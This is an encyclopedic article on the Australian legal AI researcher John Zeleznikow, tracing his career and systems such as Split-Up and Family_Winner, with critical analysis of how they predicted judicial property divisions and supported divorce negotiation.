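# John Zeleznikow: career, legal AI systems and views on AI in law

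## His training, posts, collaborators and books

John Zeleznikow (born 1950) is an Australian scholar of artificial intelligence and law who trained as a pure mathematician and retrained in computing in his mid-thirties. He builds and writes about legal decision support systems, which help people reach or predict legal decisions without making the decisions for them. He is best known for Split-Up, which used machine learning in the 1990s to predict how an Australian judge would divide a divorcing couple's property, and for Family_Winner, which helps divorcing couples bargain. *Victoria University Business School*, an impact summary from the Australian Business Deans Council, credits his research with leading to online family dispute resolution in Australia and eight other places, including Japan and Belgium. The summary is promotional, so it is better evidence of what his university claims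 than of his actual influence.

Zeleznikow (2019) gave the fullest account of his career in *Reflections on My Journey in Using Information Technology*, where he described it as a slow change of mind about what judges do. That essay is almost the only source for his motives and for the stories of how he met the people he worked with. Other sources also cover his degrees and posts, but they sometimes disagree with the essay and with each other.

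### Mathematics, 1969 to 1985

He entered Monash University in Melbourne in March 1969 to take a science degree, though by his own account he had wanted to be a barrister and had "zero interest in science". From 1970 he studied only mathematics. He began tutoring in 1972, finished his degree with first-class honours that December, and stayed on for a doctorate.

Zeleznikow wrote his thesis, *On Regular Semigroups, Semirings and Rings*, under Thomas Eric Hall, according to his Mathematics Genealogy Project entry. A semigroup is a set with one associative operation, meaning (ab)c = a(bc), and it is regular if every element a has some x with axa = a. A semiring has two such operations, an addition and a multiplication that distributes over it, but it need not allow subtraction. The usual example is the whole numbers from zero upwards. Zeleznikow showed that if the multiplication in a semiring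 has certain properties, the addition must have extra structure. He reported in 2019 that Google Scholar showed only 17 citations of this very abstract work in forty years, half of them from his own follow-up papers. One of those papers, from 2013, applied semirings to data mining.

He submitted the thesis in June 1979. The Mathematics Genealogy Project dates the doctorate to 1979, while his Victoria University staff profile dates it to 1980. Both can be right if Monash conferred the degree some months after he submitted. The profile similarly dates his first degree to 1973, although he finished it in December 1972.

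As a doctoral student, he was also vice-president of Victorian Young Labour in 1974–75 and a member of the Caulfield City Council from August 1977 to August 1979. He wrote that he left politics because he had concluded that it rewarded connections and loyalty to the party line more than ability.

In 1979 there were too many pure mathematicians and few academic jobs for them in Australia, so Zeleznikow took an assistant professorship at Northern Illinois University in De Kalb. In 1982 he sat the American law school admission test, and Monash accepted him to study law from 1983, but he never took up the place. He went instead to Mount Holyoke, a women's college in Massachusetts, again as an assistant professor of mathematics. None of his three qualifications is in law, so nearly every system he worked on needed a practising or academic lawyer to supply the legal knowledge.

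### Computing, and law as a set of rules

He returned to Melbourne in January 1985 and in March began a graduate diploma in computing at the University of Melbourne, because he wanted an academic job and the field had openings. Before he was halfway through, the Royal Melbourne Institute of Technology (RMIT) offered him a lectureship, which Victoria University dates from June 1985. He completed the diploma while teaching, in 1987 according to the profile. About a year after the RMIT offer, he won a French government fellowship for research at Université Paris VI, and around the same time he moved to the computer science department at La Trobe University, also in Melbourne. The exact month of the move is uncertain, though the year is fairly certain. Victoria University lists him at RMIT until December 1987 and at La Trobe from January 1987, so one of those dates is wrong unless he held both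 posts for a year.

He became interested in law through logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules as logical statements and the computer works out what follows from them. John Lloyd, a former colleague from Melbourne's mathematics department, encouraged him to work on it. A prominent demonstration at the time came from Imperial College London, where Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and others had written the British Nationality Act as a logic program and published the result in 1986. Their program is the standard example of rule-based reasoning, which models law as if-then rules. One rule, very roughly, is that if a child is born in the United Kingdom and one parent is a British citizen, then the child is a British citizen.

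Zeleznikow recalled looking at this with awe. He thought robots replacing judges was the future of law, but he later dropped that belief, and in Victoria University's *Robo-justice useful, but will never replace humans* he held that some situations would always need a human judge. He calls his early outlook legal positivism, meaning that legal outcomes follow from applying stated rules to facts, which is a looser use of the term than legal philosophers would accept. For them, positivism is mainly the thesis that social facts make something law, whatever its moral merit. H. L. A. Hart, its best-known modern defender, thought that judges have real discretion when the rules don't settle a case. Zeleznikow's view in the 1980s was closer to a doctrine he has described as German conceptualism, in which every legal term has one correct meaning and judging reduces to logic.

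### La Trobe and the Donald Berman laboratory

Two lawyers changed Zeleznikow's mind. The first was Dan Hunter, a young Melbourne lawyer with a computer science degree, whom he met at a meeting of the Victorian Society for Computers and Law. Hunter persuaded him that the nationality program had overlooked the vagueness and imprecision of legal language, and they wrote several papers and a book on the problem. Zeleznikow says their work aimed to convince practising lawyers that artificial intelligence deserved their interest, and that it led to "no substantive practical applications". Hunter worked at the law firm Freehills, then at Deakin University and the University of Melbourne, and became known for his work in intellectual property law. In 2019 he was at Swinburne University in Melbourne.

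The other lawyer was Donald Berman, a law professor at Northeastern University in Boston. In 1989 Berman and his colleague Carole Hafner, a computer scientist, published an article on how artificial intelligence might help with what they called the crisis in the American legal system. Zeleznikow read it and wrote to Berman, who replied at once with an invitation. Zeleznikow stayed with him in December 1990 and visited almost every year afterwards. He regards Berman and Hafner as co-founders of the artificial intelligence and law research community, and Berman as his mentor. In 1992 Berman came to La Trobe to teach its first graduate course in the subject. He died in 1997.

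Hunter and Berman moved Zeleznikow towards legal realism, by which he means the view that judges also decide for reasons their judgments do not state. A software developer who is a positivist can in principle encode the rules from the statute, while a realist has to work out what judges do from their decisions. Berman challenged the La Trobe group to see whether machine learning could do that.

The group worked as a laboratory for artificial intelligence and law named after Berman. Its members, besides Zeleznikow and Hunter, were Andrew Stranieri, George Vossos, Mark Gawler, Emilia Bellucci, Jean Hall and Subha Viswanathan. The laboratory taught graduate courses, hosted visitors, won Australian Research Council grants and produced honours and doctoral graduates. Zeleznikow's first project in the field was a model of workers' compensation law in the state of Victoria. Alan Schwartz of the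 legal publisher Anstat had suggested it, and the solicitor Graeme Taylor worked on it with Zeleznikow. The project led to the IKBALS systems, which combined rules with case-based reasoning. A case-based reasoning program resolves a new case by comparing it with past cases and adapting their outcomes, and it also explains why an earlier case is or is not similar to the new one.

Berman's 1992 course also led to a collaboration with Victoria Legal Aid, the state body that funds lawyers for people who cannot afford them. Domenico Calabro, then its director of education, attended the course and thought this kind of software could widen access to justice. For about fifteen years, the laboratory's researchers built systems for Victoria Legal Aid and received legal advice in return, which partly made up for the missing law degree.

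Stranieri began working with Zeleznikow as a computer science student at La Trobe. He was the lead author of the main paper on Split-Up, published in 1999, and later held an industry-linked postdoctoral award to build web-based legal systems. In 2002 he founded a company, JUSTSYS, to develop the tools further, and he left La Trobe for the University of Ballarat, where the company was based. Bellucci, also a La Trobe student, wrote her doctorate under Zeleznikow. Their earliest joint paper in Victoria University's online list of his publications dates from 2001 and is about negotiation support. That work became Family_Winner, with which the pair won their heat of the ABC television programme *The New Inventors* on 16 November 2005. She was still writing with him in 2019, on how to measure trust in online dispute resolution.

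Zeleznikow also supervised work outside law. Vladimir Brusic completed a doctorate under him at La Trobe in 2001, and their joint papers are about mining biological and immunological databases. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists only Brusic as his student, but Victoria University says he has supervised twenty doctorates.

The laboratory closed in 2002. Zeleznikow had gone to Edinburgh and Stranieri to Ballarat, and there seems to have been no one else to run it.

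### Edinburgh, Victoria University and after

According to Victoria University, he took up his Edinburgh post in March 2001. He directed the Joseph Bell Centre for Forensic Statistics and Legal Reasoning, in the University of Edinburgh's law school, and held a research fellowship at Glasgow Caledonian University from the same month until September 2003. In 2002 and 2003 he wrote with Jeroen Keppens about software that generates plausible crime scenarios from evidence, and from 2004 he wrote with Giles Oatley about finding patterns in burglary data. Unlike his work on dividing marital property, this research was for police and investigators.

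Some pages still present the Edinburgh directorship as current. The table of roles in his Victoria University profile lists it as continuing to the present, but the profile's text places it among his previous positions. ICISET's *Professor John Zeleznikow*, an undated conference biography, contains the same contradiction. The text is surely right and the table out of date. In the table, his visiting posts at Bar-Ilan University in Israel (from 1998), Poznan University of Business and Economics (from 2008) and Tallinn University of Technology (from 2015) all end in November 2019, and a committee seat both begins and ends that month. The table was probably last updated then, so the date is not good evidence of when he left the three posts.

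Zeleznikow began working with Arno Lodder after the move to Scotland. Lodder had published a book in 1999 that modelled legal justification as a dialogue between two parties. Zeleznikow does not describe how they met, but their first paper together, written with Bellucci, appeared in 2004. Both were interested in online dispute resolution (ODR), which uses internet technology to help settle disputes by negotiation, mediation or adjudication. Zeleznikow had come to it through Victoria Legal Aid and the question of how to help people who go to court without a lawyer. In 2005 he and Lodder set out a three-step model that combined Lodder's dialogue tools with Zeleznikow and Bellucci's bargaining software. They were still publishing together in 2012.

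By then Zeleznikow had long been back in Melbourne, where he was professor of information systems in Victoria University's business school and, for a time, associate dean for research in the Faculty of Business and Law. The university gives no starting date. A fair guess is that he arrived between 2002 and 2005, because he was in Scotland from 2001 and a Victoria University research unit published the proceedings of a Melbourne conference, including a paper of his, in 2005. At the university he also began researching sport. The Australian Institute of Sport and Tennis Australia provided money and advice for his work on tennis analytics, and in 2013 he published a paper on what predicts success in the elimination race in track cycling. In 2017 he and Elisabeth Wilson-Evered received a grant of A$55,691 to study how separating parents use and abuse social media. Wilson-Evered later co-wrote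 his most recent monograph.

His present position is not entirely clear. *Entrevista con el profesor John Zeleznikow* (2023), an interview by Josefa D. Ruiz Resa in a University of Granada law journal, lists him as a professor at both Victoria University and La Trobe's law school. Its references include web pages visited in October 2022, so he probably held both posts that year. The Universidad de Granada's September 2023 notice for a course he was to teach mentions La Trobe but not Victoria University, and adds that he was a visiting scholar at Granada. Universidad de Granada's *Curso sobre Artificial Intelligence, Law and Online Dispute Resolution* (2024), dated 15 October, repeats this description for the next year's course. If he left Victoria University, he most likely did so between late 2022 and the autumn of 2023. But Zeleznikow's syllabus for the second course, *Artificial Intelligence,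 Law and Online Dispute Resolution* (2024), still gave a Victoria University email address, so he may have kept some connection there.

His last firmly dated affiliations are from autumn 2024, when he was a professor at La Trobe and a visiting scholar at Granada. It is unclear from the notices whether the La Trobe title is salaried or honorary. His host in Granada was a research unit on digital society, security and the protection of rights. Universidad de Granada's *Curso. Artificial Intelligence, Law and Online Dispute Resolution*, from the unit's news pages, also announced a seminar there in September 2023 with Fahimeh Abedi, his co-author on security and trust in ODR. The 2024 course had ten sessions, the last on 9 January 2025. In roughly the order he encountered them, it covered the British Nationality Act, case-based reasoning, Split-Up and Family_Winner, and ChatGPT.

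### The four monographs

Each of his monographs has a different co-author. According to the profile, he has eight books in all, presumably including edited volumes such as the workshop proceedings he and Lodder edited in 2005.

| Year | Title | Co-author | Publisher | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | *Building Intelligent Legal Information Systems* | Dan Hunter | Kluwer | How to represent legal knowledge in software and reason with it |
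| 2005 | *Knowledge Discovery from Legal Databases* | Andrew Stranieri | Springer | Data mining in law, from choosing the cases to testing the finished system |
| 2010 | *Enhanced Dispute Resolution through the Use of Information Technology* | Arno Lodder | Cambridge University Press | Software support for settling disputes |
| 2021 | *Online Family Dispute Resolution* | Elisabeth Wilson-Evered | Springer Nature | How people and technology should fit together when families settle disputes online |

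## Computer models of how judges decide

The British Nationality Act program, which Zeleznikow admired in the 1980s, works well where the Act sets conditions that anyone can check, such as where a child was born. But the Act also requires applicants for naturalisation to be of good character, and nobody can list in advance everything that good character includes. Legal theorists call such terms open-textured because rules cannot fully fix how they apply. Stranieri and Zeleznikow (2000), in *Knowledge Discovery for Decision Support in Law*, explained open texture with an example from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who introduced the idea. Suppose we define gold as a deep yellow substance with a certain spectrum. If someone then found a substance with the right spectrum but the wrong colour, we would have to decide whether to call it gold.

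A programmer can avoid the problem by having the program ask its user whether the applicant is of good character. That helps only users who already know how courts treat the phrase, and most people without a lawyer don't know this.

Zeleznikow and Hunter's second objection concerned explanation. A logic program's reasons for an answer are the rules it used to reach it. In their 1994 book, *Building Intelligent Legal Information Systems*, they said that judges often decide first, partly from their own biases, and then find a legal rule to justify the decision. If so, a program could reproduce a judge's written reasons perfectly and still be a poor model of how she decided. Zeleznikow and his co-authors took this view of judges from the legal realists and did not test it.

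The book's answer was to keep rules for the structured parts of law and use case-based reasoning for open-textured terms, which a program can interpret by analogy with earlier decisions. In *The benefits and dangers of using machine learning*, Zeleznikow (2023) listed the advantages the book claimed for using cases: a program can reason from a few cases without encoding a whole body of possibly contradictory rules, and its accuracy can improve as more cases are added. One difficulty he noted is that the common law requires judges to decide similar cases similarly but does not define similarity.

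### IKBALS

The La Trobe laboratory tried this mixture in the IKBALS (Intelligent Knowledge Based Legal Systems) project. The first two versions dealt with a 1989 Victorian statute on accident compensation, particularly whether an injured worker was entitled to payments. IKBALS I was an object-oriented program that reasoned with rules. IKBALS II added case-based reasoning and information retrieval, and its parts communicated through a "blackboard", a shared area of memory where each part posted results for the others.

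After the Victorian Labor government lost office in October 1992, the compensation law changed significantly and the group abandoned the application. Zeleznikow recalled that they still wanted to build a system of this kind, so they looked for another area of law and a lawyer willing to help. They found Allan Moore, who practised credit law.

IKBALS III, the credit law version, linked rules and cases more closely. An induction algorithm derived rules from past cases, and the program used those rules as an index for finding similar cases. It also illustrated its rule-based explanations with examples from the cases. Cooperating software agents replaced the central blackboard.

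It is unclear how widely the credit law work was used outside the laboratory. In 1993 George Vossos, Zeleznikow and colleagues reported converting a prototype, the Credit Act Advisory System, into a commercial system. This seems to conflict with Zeleznikow's remark that his work with Hunter led to no practical applications, but he may have meant only their writing for practising lawyers, which he describes separately from IKBALS. Alternatively, the product may have existed but had few users. His retrospective does not mention it, which would be odd if many lawyers had used it.

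### Split-Up and the division of property

Marital property is harder to model than credit law because it depends on judicial discretion. This is a judge's freedom to weigh relevant factors when the law does not say how to combine them. Australia's Family Law Act 1975 gives judges what lawyers call a shopping list of factors, without weights. Two judges can agree on the facts and the law and still divide the property in different, equally valid ways.

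Zeleznikow has given two accounts of how the project began. In 1997 he and Stranieri wrote in *Using soft computing to model discretionary decision-making in the Split Up system* that Justice Graham of the Family Court had asked them for a system in November 1991, and that they had hesitated because they thought the Act too discretionary to model. In 2019 Zeleznikow said that Richard Ingleby, a family law scholar, had suggested using machine learning and then introduced the group to Graham. The first version, in 1992, used only rules and ignored discretion, though its developers said its answers were reasonably accurate.

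*Using Toulmin Argumentation to develop an Online Dispute Resolution Environment* (Zeleznikow, 2005) divides the judge's work into five steps. The judge identifies the couple's property, values it, decides which assets belong in the common pool, decides what percentage of the pool each party gets, and makes an order to that effect. Split-Up covers the third and fourth steps.

The common pool involves little discretion, so the developers used rules for it. Their expert was Renata Alexander, who had worked for more than twenty years at the Legal Aid Commission of Victoria. Turning transcripts of interviews with her into if-then rules was slow. The developers instead asked her to draw her conversation with an imaginary client as diagrams, and in thirteen one-hour sessions she produced 51 diagrams with 230 nodes.

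For the percentage, the developers wanted to learn the weights from judges' past decisions, so they used neural networks, which are sets of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network's outputs come close to the known outcomes of past cases.

The training data came from 400 unreported cases at the Family Court's Melbourne registry. The court did not allow the researchers to take data out of the registry, so they read the judgments and recorded the facts by hand. They excluded cases that also involved custody or child welfare, leaving 103 that concerned only property. This made the task manageable but the sample less typical, since the project's experts thought that child welfare strongly influences property decisions.

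The developers chose commonplace cases over landmark ones, which change the law for later cases. A single commonplace case doesn't change the law, but a large number of them show how judges usually exercise their discretion.

### From 94 factors to one percentage

The experts identified 94 relevant factors. The 1997 paper gives 99, apparently because it describes an earlier version. By the usual rules of thumb, a single network with 94 inputs would have needed tens of thousands of cases. Many of the values would also have been missing, because the factors about children don't apply to a childless marriage.

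The developers therefore broke the problem into a hierarchy of 35 smaller ones. At the top, the percentage depends on the husband's past contributions relative to the wife's, his future needs relative to hers, and the couple's wealth. Contributions in turn depend on direct contributions, indirect contributions, homemaking and the length of the marriage, and so on down to facts a user can enter, such as the number of years married. Neural networks handled the 20 problems that involved discretion, while experts wrote rules for the other 15, which were well enough understood. The experts also decided which factors mattered and how they were connected, so the networks learned only how to weigh them.

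Each of the 35 problems is set out as an argument, using a structure that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. The data are the facts, and the claim is the conclusion drawn from them. The warrant is the reason the claim follows from the data, and the backing is the authority for the warrant, usually a statute or precedent. The claim of one argument becomes part of the data for the next.

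Zeleznikow and Stranieri gave an example. Suppose the husband contributed much more than the wife, both directly and indirectly, and about the same in the home. The contributions argument takes these facts and concludes that he contributed much more overall. (The length of the marriage belongs in this argument too, but the example leaves it out.)

That conclusion goes into the top argument with two others, that the parties have similar future needs and that the marriage is of average wealth. The top network has fifteen inputs, one for each of the five possible values of its three factors, and the program switches on the input that applies for each factor. The signals pass through twelve intermediate units to thirteen outputs, which stand for the divisions, from 10 to 90 per cent, that the developers thought judges chose between in practice. Here the network predicts that the husband will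 receive 65 per cent. If the common pool were worth A$400,000, he would get A$260,000 and his wife A$140,000.

A user who doubts the 65 per cent first sees the three facts behind it. If she doubts that the husband contributed much more, she can open the argument that led to that conclusion. If she accepts the facts but not the reasoning, the program displays the warrant, which is that courts reward past contributions and take future needs into account if they are significant. The backing for this warrant is section 79(4) of the Act and *Noel v Noel*. In *Split up*, Stranieri and Zeleznikow (1998) named judges, court registrars, mediators and lawyers as the intended users and thought they would all rely on such explanations.

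These explanations do not describe what the network did. The warrant for the contributions argument treats direct, indirect and homemaking contributions as equally important, but the network could have learned quite different weights. Zeleznikow and Stranieri defended separating explanation from prediction on the realist ground that judges' written reasons also need not describe how they reached their decisions. A litigant may find that less reassuring, because the respectable legal reason she gets may have played no part in the prediction. The developers also left out Toulmin's rebuttals, the exceptions that would defeat a claim, because they were difficult to program, so the user sees only the argument for a figure.

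Hunter was among the sceptics about neural networks in law. In a 1999 survey, he argued that legal reasoning is not like recognising patterns in what we see or hear, and that statistical methods cannot justify their conclusions as well as programs that reason with explicit rules.

### How well Split-Up predicted

The developers tested the networks by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the cases into five groups, trained a network on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. They then counted the places between the network's answer and the judge's on the ordered list of outputs. Around the middle of the top network's list, one place equals five percentage points. They considered a difference of five points minor and a difference of twenty points a real error.

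The top network was more than half a place off in 31 per cent of cases, more than one place off in 16 per cent, and more than two places off in 12 per cent. It was more than three places off in 3 per cent, a figure that is less impressive than it looks because the developers stopped training once errors of three or more places had fallen to that level.

For 103 cases this is a respectable result. However, the figures are for individual networks, and a real prediction passes through a chain of them, so an early mistake can affect the final prediction. The developers removed some cases that contradicted others if their experts thought the judge had made a mistake. They admitted that this was subjective. Removing those cases probably made the rest easier to predict, and it removed some of the disagreement between judges that the project was meant to study.

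The main test of the whole system compared its predictions with those of eight lawyers on the same three cases. The 1999 paper called the results favourable. A year later Stranieri and Zeleznikow added that Split-Up had sometimes produced answers "quite at odds" with the lawyers', and they mostly blamed the small training set. Three cases are too few to show how often that would happen. Agreement with lawyers is also only indirect evidence that the system could predict judges' decisions, which was its purpose.

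Split-Up also reflected the time and place of its training cases, which judges had decided in 1993, mostly in Melbourne. The developers thought that judges in the outlying states were more conservative. In 2003 they revised the arguments with experts from Victoria Legal Aid, because judges had begun to treat domestic abuse as a negative contribution to the marriage and to award spousal maintenance again. The hierarchical structure made such changes easier, since each affected only part of it. But a network cannot learn judges' new attitudes without new cases. In 2000 the group was trying to increase the training set tenfold, but in 2019 and 2023 Zeleznikow still gave its size as 103 cases.

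Split-Up's best-known prediction was for a case it was not built to handle, the divorce of Prince Charles and Princess Diana. The *Daily Telegraph* in London asked Zeleznikow to run the system on it in July 1996. He objected that the couple did not live in Australia, that their marriage was not commonplace and that nobody knew what they owned. The journalists said they only wanted an interesting article, and he agreed for the publicity. Split-Up treated Diana as a single mother who had lost her job and awarded her 70 per cent.

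In a 2022 survey of the field by Governatori et al., Matthias Grabmair reviewed the 1999 paper and described its comparison with lawyers as "a small evaluation experiment". He thought Split-Up's early use of neural networks had limited influence, as they became much rarer in published work on AI and law between 1999 and 2017. He valued Split-Up more for using small networks inside a structure lawyers could follow, and thought this approach was still a reference point for explainable systems.

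### Which legal tasks suit machine learning

Split-Up's developers believed it worked because it had the right kind of task. They first sorted legal tasks on two scales, and in 2007 Zeleznikow, Kannai and Uri Schild added a third. A task is bounded if we know all the issues that bear on it. It is well-defined if we can measure those issues and know how they combine, and otherwise it is undefined. The third scale runs from binary decisions, with two possible outcomes, to continuous ones, with indefinitely many. Dividing each scale in two gives eight types of task.

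| Task | Issues | How they combine | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian age pension | Bounded | Well-defined | Binary: entitled or not |
| Sentencing in England, 1980s and 1990s | Bounded | Undefined | A range of sentences |
| Refugee status in Australia | Probably bounded | Undefined | Binary: granted or refused |
| Percentage split of marital property | Bounded | Undefined | Thirteen, so towards the continuous end |
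| Child welfare after divorce | Unbounded | Undefined | Continuous |

In Zeleznikow's example of an easy case, a man qualifies for a pension if he is at least 67 and his income is below a threshold, so a programmer can write the rule without learning it from data. At the other extreme, nobody can list everything that might matter to a child's welfare, so a developer does not know what to record from past cases. Machine learning is useful between these extremes, where we know what the judge considers but not how much weight each consideration gets, though it still needs many commonplace cases. Where there are enough landmark cases, Zeleznikow prefers case-based reasoning, because lawyers already argue from such cases by analogy.

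The third scale mainly concerns how much harm a mistake can do. Machine learning can handle yes-or-no questions well, but a wrong answer about refugee status may send someone home to be killed, while an error of five percentage points in a property prediction does much less harm. Zeleznikow therefore considers machine learning most appropriate for bounded, undefined tasks with many outcomes, and possible for binary ones.

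The scheme's weak point is boundedness, which in practice means that experts believe they have thought of nearly every relevant factor. The developers considered property division bounded and child custody unbounded, although their experts had told them that child welfare affects how property is divided. The scheme is still useful for ruling tasks out, because there is little point in collecting data if experts cannot agree on a list of factors.

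Stranieri and Zeleznikow turned this into a general method in their 2005 book, *Knowledge Discovery from Legal Databases*. A developer selects suitable cases, cleans the data, breaks the problem into parts, finds patterns in each part and evaluates the result. Every stage requires legal knowledge. In many fields, for example, two records with the same facts but different outcomes suggest a recording error, whereas in law both may be correct, because judges have discretion. They also recommend the method for civil law countries such as France, where judges rely more on codes but still exercise some discretion.

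### The legal aid systems

Victoria Legal Aid had a practical reason to want such tools. Around 2000, according to Zeleznikow, it spent 60 per cent of its operating budget on deciding who should receive aid, which provided no service to clients. Applicants had to pass a financial test and then a merits test, which included predicting how the case would turn out.

GetAid, a web-based system, modelled how the agency's assessors applied the merits test. Experts could draw the statutory guidelines as a decision tree, but could not do the same for their judgement of whether a defendant was likely to be acquitted, so the developers modelled that judgement with eight Toulmin arguments. In one, the conclusion about whether the police had obtained evidence illegally depended on whether they had acted without authorisation, put the accused under duress or failed to mention the right to silence.

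Victoria Legal Aid's clients were meant to start using GetAid in mid-2003, but they never did. Staff used it in house for five years before the agency discarded it, for reasons Zeleznikow does not give. Those five years of routine work are more practical use than he reports for any of his other systems.

The group also built a sentencing system with 23 arguments to train new lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid. It modelled sentencing in the Victorian Magistrates' Court, which depends on aims such as punishment, rehabilitation and protecting the community. In 1997, Zeleznikow and Stranieri had been reluctant to model discretion in criminal law because they thought it was unbounded, since lawyers can raise so many different issues in court.

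Stranieri and John Yearwood were more cautious with EMBRACE, which modelled refugee decisions as 200 arguments. They considered the subject too politically sensitive for machine predictions, so the program organised the reasoning and helped draft decisions, but people reached the conclusions.

### His own standard of testing

In 1999, the same year as the main Split-Up paper, Stranieri and Zeleznikow published *The evaluation of legal knowledge based systems*, on how to test such software. In 2013, Zeleznikow and Jack Conrad, a researcher at Thomson Reuters, examined how often papers at the field's main conference evaluated the systems they described. They did the same for the field's main journal in 2015.

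Split-Up's developers published error rates for individual networks, compared the system with lawyers and with written judgments, and collected opinions from judges, mediators and others, most of whom were impressed. These evaluations give only limited evidence of how far a user should trust the system's final percentage. To measure that, the developers would have had to run the complete system on a good number of new judgments and report how far its predictions were from the judges' decisions.

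There is less evidence for the other systems. Zeleznikow's retrospective describes the design of IKBALS in some detail but gives no test results. For GetAid, he reports the years of use but not how often its advice matched the assessors' decisions or whether it reduced the cost of making them.

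## Software for negotiation and online dispute resolution

Split-Up predicts what a judge would order, but most disputes end without a judge's order. *Managing Negotiation Knowledge with the Goal of developing Negotiation Decision Support Systems* (Bellucci and Zeleznikow, 2005) cited a Dutch survey in which about 48 per cent of disputes ended in an out-of-court settlement and only 4 per cent in litigation. People who settle can still use a prediction to see what to expect if the talks fail. Roger Fisher and William Ury called this a party's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, in their 1981 book *Getting to Yes*. People who don't know their BATNA may accept an offer worse than the likely court result, or turn down a better one.

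In Bellucci and Zeleznikow's example, Split-Up predicts that a wife will get 65 per cent of the property if the court accepts her claims and 42 per cent if it accepts her husband's. She offers him 40 per cent if she gets custody of the children. They advise him to accept if he thinks his chance of winning is below 50 per cent, but the percentages alone don't justify this. He would get 58 per cent if he won and 35 per cent if he lost, so with an even chance he could expect an average of 46.5 per cent in court. Her offer is better than going to court only if his chance is below about 22 per cent. Near even odds, the advice holds only if avoiding legal fees and further conflict, which they also mention, is worth about 6.5 per cent of the property to him. That is quite possible for a couple with few assets, but he needs to know his chances and costs as well as the two predictions.

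### How Family_Winner divides property

A party can use its BATNA to decide when to walk away, but not to find a deal. Family_Winner looks for trade-offs, in which each party gives up what it values less to get what it values more. Zeleznikow and Bellucci adapted it from Adjusted Winner, a procedure for dividing goods that Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published in 1996.

Each party spreads 100 points over the disputed items, which forces both to set priorities. The program starts with the item on which the ratings are furthest apart, because it should be easy to settle and professional mediators had told the developers that settling easy items first improves the mood. If the parties can settle the item as a whole, the program gives it to whoever rated it higher. Otherwise it asks them to break the item into smaller issues and rate those. Bellucci and Zeleznikow pointed out that having more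 issues can make agreement easier, because the parties need more than one issue to make trades.

After allocating each item, the program changes the ratings of the remaining items linked to it. It compensates the party who lost the item, which improves that party's chances in later allocations, and it adjusts the winner's ratings too. The developers worked out the amounts from mediation transcripts supplied by the Australian Institute of Family Studies. They called the formulae complex and did not print them in the conference paper. The program finally produces a list of who gets what, which a mediator then tries to turn into an acceptable agreement.

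The following example is invented, including its simple rule for adjusting ratings. A and B are divorcing, and A looks after the children.

| Item | Value | A's rating | B's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, after the mortgage | A$160,000 | 50 | 30 |
| Pension | A$440,000 | 20 | 40 |
| Holiday home | A$200,000 | 30 | 30 |

Suppose that after allocating an item, the program adds a tenth of the loser's rating for it to each of the loser's remaining ratings, and subtracts a tenth of the winner's rating for it from each of the winner's. The house and the pension have equally large gaps, so the program can begin with the house, which goes to A. Her ratings fall by 5, to 15 for the pension and 25 for the holiday home, and B's rise by 3, to 43 and 33. The pension therefore goes to B. A's rating for the holiday home then rises to 26.5 and B's falls to 28.7, so B gets the holiday home as well.

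Both may well be satisfied. A has the house, which she wanted most, and B has items to which he gave 70 of his 100 points. But A's share is worth only A$160,000 out of A$800,000, or 20 per cent. If a court would have awarded her 60 per cent, she has received A$320,000 less than she would have in court.

Adjusted Winner would not have helped much. It equalises the parties' points, so it would also give A a third of the holiday home, leaving each party with 60 points. In money, her share would still be only 28 per cent. Both procedures work from what the parties want, without taking account of what the items are worth or what the law would give each party.

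### Satisfaction and justice

When family lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid evaluated Family_Winner in December 2002, they were very impressed by its trade-offs but said that it ignored justice. Bellucci and Zeleznikow connected this problem with an argument by Renata Alexander, Split-Up's legal expert, that women tend to be more reluctant than men to continue a conflict and more likely to give up their legal rights in mediation. For example, a mother may let her husband keep most of the property if she can be the children's main carer. Both parents then get what they asked for, but the children grow up with less money.

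The argument that adults are entitled to make bargains that a court would not impose is reasonable for a childless couple who both know their BATNAs and are not afraid of each other. It is much weaker if the couple has children, because children's interests come first in Australian family law and children have no points to allocate.

Bellucci and Zeleznikow largely accepted the objection and concluded that the program suited workplace and business negotiations better. They reported that its advice closely resembled Victoria Legal Aid's 2000–2003 agreement with its staff and matched the outcome of the 1988 hijacking of a Kuwaiti airliner. This is weak evidence because the outcomes were already known and the hijackers presumably did not supply their own ratings. In a third test, on a company merger, the program reached the same settlement as Brams and Taylor had, which mainly shows that two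 related methods can agree.

In 2006 Zeleznikow and Bellucci presented Family_Mediator, an extension of Family_Winner meant to consider fairness as well as the parties' interests. They also explained how people could rate items in words instead of numbers. A later version used seven terms, from "irrelevant", worth no points, to "essential", worth 60, and scaled each party's total to 100.

AssetDivider dealt with the objection more directly. Abrahams, Bellucci and Zeleznikow (2010), in *Incorporating Fairness into Development of an Integrated Multi-agent Online Dispute Resolution Environment*, explained that its users also enter the dollar value of each item and the percentage each party should receive. A mediator can choose the percentage from experience or take it from a program such as Split-Up. AssetDivider provisionally gives an item to the party who rated it higher. If this takes that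 party over the limit, the item goes back into the negotiation. After a successful allocation, only the loser's ratings change.

With a 60/40 split in A's favour, this would stop B from taking the pension, because his limit would be A$320,000. A would get the house and B could still get the holiday home. Neither could then take the whole pension without going over their limit, so somebody would have to divide it.

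The developers' example, a divorce case from the counselling and mediation organisation Relationships Australia, went more smoothly. The husband was entitled to 40 per cent of A$270,000, or A$108,000, and received a boat, shares, savings and his car, worth A$110,000. The wife got the house and her car. The husband's share is close to the target but exceeds the limit stated in the paper, so the program must have allowed some leeway.

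The next system, IMODRE, could divide an item or add a cash payment to reach the required percentage. In the invented case, it could split the pension, with A$320,000 going to A and A$120,000 to B, so that both received their court shares.

IMODRE also estimated the BATNA itself, using a Bayesian network, which combines an expert's starting probabilities with the facts of the case. In one example, a couple, Bob and Carol, agree that they have average wealth, that Carol has contributed more and that she will need more in future. The program calculates a 52 per cent chance that a judge would award her 60 per cent of the property and a 48 per cent chance of an equal split. It then passes on only the 60 per cent figure, although the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is about 55 per cent. Bob would have good reason to object to losing those five percentage points, since the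 two outcomes are almost equally likely.

The example also contains an arithmetic error. To bring Carol up to 60 per cent, Abrahams and colleagues add a $95,000 payment to her side but do not subtract it from Bob's. The assets they list are worth $580,000 and Carol already has $310,000 of them, so she needs only $38,000 more. If Bob paid $95,000, he would be left with about 30 per cent instead of 40. The error may be only in the printed example, but any safeguard based on percentages depends on calculating them correctly.

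### The three-step model

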